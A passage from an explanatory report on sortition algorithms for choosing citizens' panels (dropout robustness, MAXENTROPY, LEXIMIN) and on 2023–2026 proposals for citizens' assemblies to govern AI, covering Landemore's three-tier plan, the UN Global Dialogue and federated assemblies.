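It assumes, however, that members drop out independently of one another, and it places no limits on selection probabilities. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) addresses both points with an algorithm that chooses a panel that should withstand dropouts without any alternates. The algorithm plays a game against an imaginary adversary. In each round it adjusts the panel, and the adversary responds with the most damaging pattern of dropouts consistent with the estimated rates, within a margin of error that the organisers set. The average over many rounds approaches the best possible defence. During the game a volunteer can be partly on the panel, say 30%. A random rounding step then selects whole people, using each person's fraction as their selection probability, so organisers can set a minimum and a maximum probability for everyone.

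On data from six Australian assemblies, the panels ended up closer to their intended size than those of the earlier algorithm (adapted to pick a whole panel) in five cases. In one of those five, about 63 people were still left for 49 seats. Making selection probabilities nearly equal, instead of leaving them unrestricted, increased the largest quota violation by 30% to 80% of that quota's upper limit. Rounding added further violations, especially where quotas were small or tight. The experiments used independent dropouts because computing the adversary's best response in full takes too long, so they don't test what happens when many members drop out together, for example because of bad weather.

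### Drawing from every valid panel

LEXIMIN and Goldilocks both use column generation, so they draw from a short list of panels. In 2025 Marcin Gerwin and co-authors criticised LEXIMIN for this and proposed a method based on simulated annealing, a randomised search technique. They stressed that almost all of 10,000 panels it produced were different. De Azevedo and Gölz reply that this method does not guarantee that a panel meets the quotas. Their own algorithm, MAXENTROPY, does guarantee this and draws from an even wider range of panels.

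Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. When the quotas are the only restriction, the distribution with the greatest entropy gives every valid panel the same chance. In principle, organisers could do this by hand by drawing k volunteers at random, checking the quotas, and starting again if the panel fails. De Azevedo and Gölz found this easy to explain to practitioners and politicians. They also argue that a uniform draw leaves organisers no discretion beyond the quotas, and that its unpredictability makes bribery harder. With 20 or 30 quotas, though, redrawing until a panel is valid would take far too long.

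MAXENTROPY reaches the same result by counting. It goes through the pool one volunteer at a time and keeps a tally of the features already on the panel. At any point, the number of ways to complete the panel equals the number that include the next volunteer plus the number that don't. The algorithm uses dynamic programming to compute these counts, working backwards from the end of the pool. It then goes forwards and admits each volunteer with a probability equal to the share of the remaining completions that include them.

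The six-volunteer example has five valid panels. A1 is on two of them, so the algorithm admits A1 with probability 2/5. If A1 is out, three panels remain, two of which include A2, so the algorithm admits A2 with probability 2/3. Continuing in this way gives each panel a 20% chance, so the volunteers have the same unequal chances as before, with 20% each for C and D and 40% for each of the others.

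For a real assembly, the full table of counts could need about 10²⁹ entries. De Azevedo and Gölz shrink it by grouping identical volunteers, processing the pool one region at a time so that the tally covers only that region, and discarding partial panels that can no longer meet a subset of the quotas. The table usually still cannot include every quota, so the algorithm draws from the panels that meet the included quotas and rejects any that break the others. The draw remains uniform because every fully valid panel was equally likely before the rejections.

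Choosing all panels with equal probability can give volunteers unequal chances, as C and D show. A second algorithm, FAIRMAXENTROPY, therefore takes each volunteer's target probability from LEXIMIN or Goldilocks and looks for the most random distribution over panels that achieves these targets. Each volunteer gets a weight, and a panel's probability is proportional to the product of its members' weights. The algorithm samples panels, compares how often each volunteer appears with the target, adjusts the weights and repeats. In the six-volunteer example, C and D need a weight of √2 and the others a weight of 1. The product for the panel C+D is then 2, which gives it a probability of 1/3, while the four other panels have 1/6 each. Everyone's chance is 33.3%, as under LEXIMIN, but A1 can now serve with E2 as well as E1.

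### Results on 86 real pools

MAXENTROPY produced a panel in 78 of 86 real cases. The eight failures all had at least eight categories, and most had large panels. The Sortition Foundation's 110-seat case succeeded, but it took about ten minutes of counting and another six minutes to produce a single panel, and it used 50 gigabytes of memory. With LEXIMIN's probabilities as targets, the fair version handled only 48 cases. The researchers accepted some of these after as few as two rounds of adjustment, before the probabilities had reached their targets.

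Without targets, MAXENTROPY gives volunteers less equal chances than LEXIMIN and more equal chances than LEGACY. In the 47-case comparison, the Gini coefficient averaged 44% for LEXIMIN, 48% for MAXENTROPY and 51% for LEGACY. The algorithms differ more in how they treat the volunteers with the lowest chances. The median of the lowest selection probability was 5.2% under LEXIMIN, 0.8% under MAXENTROPY and 0.1% under LEGACY.

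MAXENTROPY's panels were more varied than LEXIMIN's, scoring 0.914 against 0.823 on a normalised count of the distinct combinations of features on a panel. The fair version with LEXIMIN's targets scored 0.910, so LEXIMIN's lack of variety seems to come from column generation and not from seeking equal chances. LEGACY, which also does not use column generation, scored 0.908.

The researchers also tested how well panels represented features for which organisers set no quota. They removed one category of quotas at a time, ran each algorithm, and checked how often its panels met the removed quotas anyway. For many categories the algorithms did about equally well. But in a fair number of cases, no panel on column generation's list met the removed quotas, even though suitable panels existed. This matters because no set of quotas covers everything relevant to a debate. If an organiser forgot to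 ask about home ownership, for example, every panel on the list might have too few tenants.

MAXENTROPY does less well on false answers. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that the gain from lying falls in proportion to k/n, the best possible rate. They assume that some set of feature combinations is enough to fill a valid panel and that each combination in the set belongs to at least κn + k volunteers, where κ is a fixed fraction and fewer than κn volunteers lie. The pool of twelve does not meet this condition, since it has only one male non-graduate and one female graduate. The liar is on nine of the ten valid panels, so MAXENTROPY gives him a 90% chance of selection, as LEXIMIN does. The pool of 120 meets the condition, and his chance under MAXENTROPY there is 49.7%. In a pool of 1,200 it would be 9.1%, while LEXIMIN would still give him 91%.

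The proven bound is useless at realistic sizes, however, because it contains a factor of 1/κ^k. For a 30-seat panel, this factor is about a billion even if κ is close to one half. The researchers did not simulate lying in their 86 pools, so how well MAXENTROPY resists it in practice is unknown.

A public draw is also harder to arrange. MAXENTROPY does not produce a short list of panels whose probabilities can be rounded, so the organisers have to sample the numbered panels for a uniform lottery. With 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 sampled panels, there is a 99% probability that every volunteer's share of the list is within 2.5 percentage points of their true chance. With the usual 1,000 panels, the margin is about 7.8 points, and some volunteers with low chances might not appear on the list. Sampling the list does not change anyone's overall chance, but onlookers who estimate it by counting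 the panels a volunteer is on would get a distorted estimate.

De Azevedo and Gölz have released the code, which needs no commercial solver. In April 2026, Panelot did not yet offer MAXENTROPY. The planned version will sample 10,000 panels, show each volunteer's estimated chance of selection and supply the list of panels for a physical lottery.

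## 2023 to 2026: proposals for citizens' assemblies on AI

Selection algorithms are used once there is an organiser, a topic and a pool of volunteers. Proposals for citizens' assemblies on AI deal with the decisions that come before this, and they come mostly from political theorists and campaigners. The most persistent of these is Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale.

### A global assembly under the UN

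In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus told the US Congress that AI needed a regulator comparable to the Food and Drug Administration. A month later Landemore, Andrew Sorota (a researcher at Schmidt Futures) and Audrey Tang (Taiwan's digital minister) objected in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023) that neither had mentioned the public. They proposed a global assembly to agree on the boundaries of AI and draft a universal bill of rights to guide its development, and local assemblies to turn these into policies for their own countries.

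The UN would commission the process, but separate groups of stakeholders, including AI leaders and experts on participation, would design and run it. Former members of citizens' assemblies would sit on the governing body. Landemore and colleagues do not say what legal force the decisions would have. They point to precedents such as the Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with an online platform that drew 5 million visitors. The precedents suggest that each element can work, but none of these bodies had authority over a technology that private companies develop across borders.

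In 2024 Landemore urged the World Economic Forum to back a permanent global citizens' assembly on climate and AI, which its supporters hoped to launch at a UN summit that September. The AI part has progressed slowly. The British non-profit Connected by Data reported in its *Annual Report 2025–26* that it was helping the Iswe Foundation write a fundraising plan for a Global Citizens' Assembly on AI.

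DemocracyNext, whose handbook recommends Panelot, argues more generally that the choice of values for AI is political, so company owners, experts and politicians should not make it alone. It proposes that people chosen by lot look for common ground that a large majority of them could accept, and hopes this would produce a clear political mandate. It does not say who would convene them or specify any binding power, and it says it has no active project on the subject.

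### Three tiers, beginning with chatbots

By August 2026, Landemore thought a full global process might take too long. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes starting with the fastest method and adding slower ones if time allows.

1. AI companies would ask their users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. AI models would condense the answers into an interim "constitution" within months and show where regions disagree.
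2. People would then deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of the draft.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or supersede the earlier texts.

Landemore asks the companies to begin the process, governments to fund and authorise the national assemblies, and the UN to convene the last one. The resulting text would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and those who flouted it would damage their reputations. Landemore adds that countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and preferential chip supplies. That threat is weakest against the countries and companies that already control the supply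 of chips.

### Who sets the pace

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models, and Altman agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that this does not stop the race, because each company and government still fears that a rival will overtake it. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only after he stops trusting the others to stay.

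A hypothetical example shows why trust matters in this game. Suppose two countries get 4 each if both slow down, a country that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and a country that slows down alone gets 0. A country that expects its rival to slow down with probability p gets 4p on average from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it slows down only if p is above 75%. Inspections that raised p from 50% to 90% would lead it to slow down without a world government to compel it.

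Inspections would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose the payoff from racing is 5 if the rival slows down and 1 if the rival races. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, the average payoff from racing is 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. That is more than 4p, the average payoff from slowing down, at every level of trust.

Landemore and Tang consider the stag hunt the better model because a lead would be temporary and might ruin everyone, including the leader. The Trump administration seems to see the payoffs differently. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the administration rejected calls for a slowdown and that Trump told reporters "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this would have a reason to press on if it had proof that its rival had slowed down.

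If the game is a stag hunt, the players need verification and a witness they all trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But the labs would engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, and Landemore and Tang doubt that this would reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments, so it seems that neither could convene it alone. The assembly would help set the pace of frontier AI. Its influence would have to come from trust, because Landemore and Tang reject coercion as the way out of a stag hunt.

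### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for which Connected by Data acts as interim secretariat, asks for something more modest. It wants existing international meetings to take in the results of public deliberation. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the campaign made a joint submission with a network of researchers on participation. In it, Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, recommends that the UN:

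- ask its scientific panel on AI to fill gaps in the evidence on public attitudes;
- invite local assemblies around the world to discuss the Dialogue's questions and report back in 2027;
- give affected communities a part in checking whether governments keep their commitments;
- reserve "docking points", such as slots on the main agenda, for a future transnational assembly.

Under this plan, local groups would convene most of the assemblies, and the UN would only have to listen and report what it did with their conclusions. In a white paper from the same campaign, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies also asks funders to pay for community assemblies and for the institutions that would connect them to global meetings.

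More than 3,000 participants attended the Dialogue in Geneva, including delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the recurring themes. That phrase can include citizens drawn by lot, but more often refers to companies and organised civil society. On 31 July, the campaign published further recommendations for the next Dialogue.

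### Deliberations already held

Meta has run the largest deliberations. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Landemore and colleagues describe the participants as randomly selected users. Two more Community Forums, in 2023 and 2024, dealt with generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long they should keep data. Each had more than 1,000 participants from several countries. Landemore thinks the forums proved that deliberation can work on a large scale, but she calls them "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" and mentions no decision that Meta changed as a result.

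Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, designed a US public assembly on high-risk AI that is closer to an ordinary citizens' assembly. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes the plan. Zhang's team would send a recruitment survey to a large random sample of American adults, then select members from the volunteers with an algorithm that balances equal chances of selection against representation by gender, race and region. Members would receive a stipend, laptops and help with childcare, hear from eight experts, and deliberate for 40 hours about internet search, face recognition and health care. The plan does not specify the number of seats. The team would publish a report and hold a launch event in Washington, but no public body had committed to acting on the report.

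In 2023 a People's Panel on AI followed the UK's AI Safety Summit for four days, questioned experts who had attended it and wrote recommendations. Davies, a supporter of the panel, judges that it added depth to the summit's discussions. He cites a more definite result from a 2025 consultation in schools, which the UK's Department for Education commissioned. Teachers used a toolkit to run discussions with more than 1,000 students over six weeks, and the department changed its standards for generative AI in schools. The students were not chosen by lot, so the case suggests that a commitment from the commissioning body can matter more than the method of selection.

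In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, it gave less biased answers than the standard model. But a small internal team, with some outside experts and input from the model, wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Landemore criticizes the company for not consulting the public on it.

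The description of Zhang's algorithm fits LEXIMIN, but it also fits several other methods. Neither LEXIMIN nor Panelot appears in the accounts of these deliberations, and no evidence has been found that any deliberation on AI has used either.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that ordinary citizens can judge a technical subject, especially when some of the information is secret. A forum post, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), responds that an assembly is well suited to setting values, such as how much risk a society will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It is poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires specialists, has to happen quickly and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had set in advance.

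This division works better for setting values than for reviewing institutions. To judge whether officials acted properly, members may need to know what the officials knew, and some of that may be secret. Setting values also depends on facts, since members need an estimate of a risk to decide how much of it to accept, and somebody has to choose the experts who provide that estimate. Landemore and Tang's assembly would be even harder to confine to values, because an assembly that set the pace of AI development would need either access to the evaluators' findings or a rule, agreed beforehand, about which findings should trigger a slowdown.

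Another problem is that assemblies take months and AI models change faster than that. Landemore's first tier is meant to supply a provisional text in the meantime. But haste is also risky, according to *world citizen assembly about ai announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post describes a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s that ranked air pollution as urgent and climate change as a problem for later. Governments might have cited that ranking for decades. Landemore would reply that later tiers can amend the first, but they can do so only if they are funded.

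On binding power, Landemore concedes that many signatories of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights violate it daily, but argues that a weak norm is still better than none. Ireland's assembly on abortion was also only advisory, but the Irish parliament could call a referendum on its recommendations. A global assembly on AI would have no such parliament. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam similarly conclude that online participation platforms in the United States and Singapore could attract people but gave them influence only if institutions committed to responding.

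The danger that a convener will capture the process is greatest in Landemore's first tier, where the companies that AI rules would constrain also ask the questions and summarise the answers. She acknowledges much of this, and cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that 25 leading models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in 88 countries. She suggests having several models debate the draft and recording their disagreements, but notes that a few labs would still control all of them. Weinberg (2026), writing for Carnegie California, doubts that democratic institutions currently have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

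Landemore's main defence is that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the texts. The comparison shows that a flawed beginning can be repaired, but it gives no reason to expect the repair soon, as women in many countries waited more than a century for it.

### What a selection algorithm would settle

If someone funded a global assembly on AI, LEXIMIN could select the panel, giving people chances as equal as the quotas allowed, and the organisers could hold the draw in public. Neither the 2023 proposal nor the three-tier plan specifies an algorithm.

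One of them is the choice of quotas. Suppose the organisers of a 100-seat American panel want it to reflect opinion on the speed of AI development. In five national polls in 2026, the share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, and Hendrix notes that each poll worded the question differently. The organisers could therefore defend reserving either 55 or 77 seats for these people. LEXIMIN would satisfy either quota, but it would not detect whether volunteers had answered dishonestly.

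Invitations are another problem. Many countries have no population register to draw names from, so a global assembly would need a substitute in each. Inviting people through chatbots would be cheap, but anyone who does not use one could not be invited, so their end-to-end probability of selection would be zero whatever the algorithm did later. Davies warns that digital methods miss people whose work and schooling AI already affects, and recommends recruiting through community organisations. That reaches more people, but the organisations then influence who hears about the assembly.

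The organisers would also have to divide the seats among countries. *Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Procaccia, one of LEXIMIN's designers, offers a method. Local assemblies form a parent assembly made up entirely of their own members, and parent assemblies can combine in the same way. Everyone in the combined population should have the same chance of a seat at each level, and each child assembly should get seats in proportion to its population, never fewer than its exact share rounded down.

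The rounding rule prevents districts from getting too few seats by chance. If an organiser drew 50 people at random from ten districts of equal size, there would be a more than 5% chance that some district got no seat. Under the rule, each district gets five seats.

Suppose two countries, with 60 million and 30 million people, each have an assembly of 30 and form a joint assembly of 30. The larger country fills 20 of the joint seats and the smaller fills ten. The chances are then:

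larger country: 30/60 million × 20/30 = 1 in 3 million

smaller country: 30/30 million × 10/30 = 1 in 3 million

The size of the national assembly cancels out, so people in both countries have the same chance. Halpern and colleagues prove that this works for any hierarchy in which each person belongs to one local assembly. If people can also join assemblies on particular topics, a more complicated algorithm may leave a child assembly one seat short of its guaranteed minimum. They have no proof for arbitrary networks, but a version of column generation found a solution in all but 15 of 6,400 simulated cases. Those 15 runs did not finish.

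If everyone in the world has an equal chance of selection, countries will have very unequal representation. In a 100-seat assembly for 8.2 billion people, each seat represents 82 million. A country of 1.45 billion would have at least 17 seats, while a country of one million would get a seat about once in 82 draws. If every country had one seat instead, a resident of the small country would be 1,450 times as likely to be selected as a resident of the large one. An algorithm can apply either rule, but governments would have to agree on which one to use.

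The scheme also defines a population as the people who have signed up, so a country where more people registered would get more seats. Halpern and colleagues suggest running it without a central authority, on smartphones, which would favour countries with better internet access. One advantage is that organisers would no longer control quotas, which the researchers describe as sometimes controversial and open to manipulation. But the scheme guarantees only equal chances for individuals and proportional seats for child assemblies, so it would not ensure a balance of men and women or of age groups unless these groups formed their own assemblies.

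*Federated Assemblies* mentions AI once, in an introductory sentence about Meta's forums. It suggests that its method could suit a global citizens' assembly, but does not propose one on AI.
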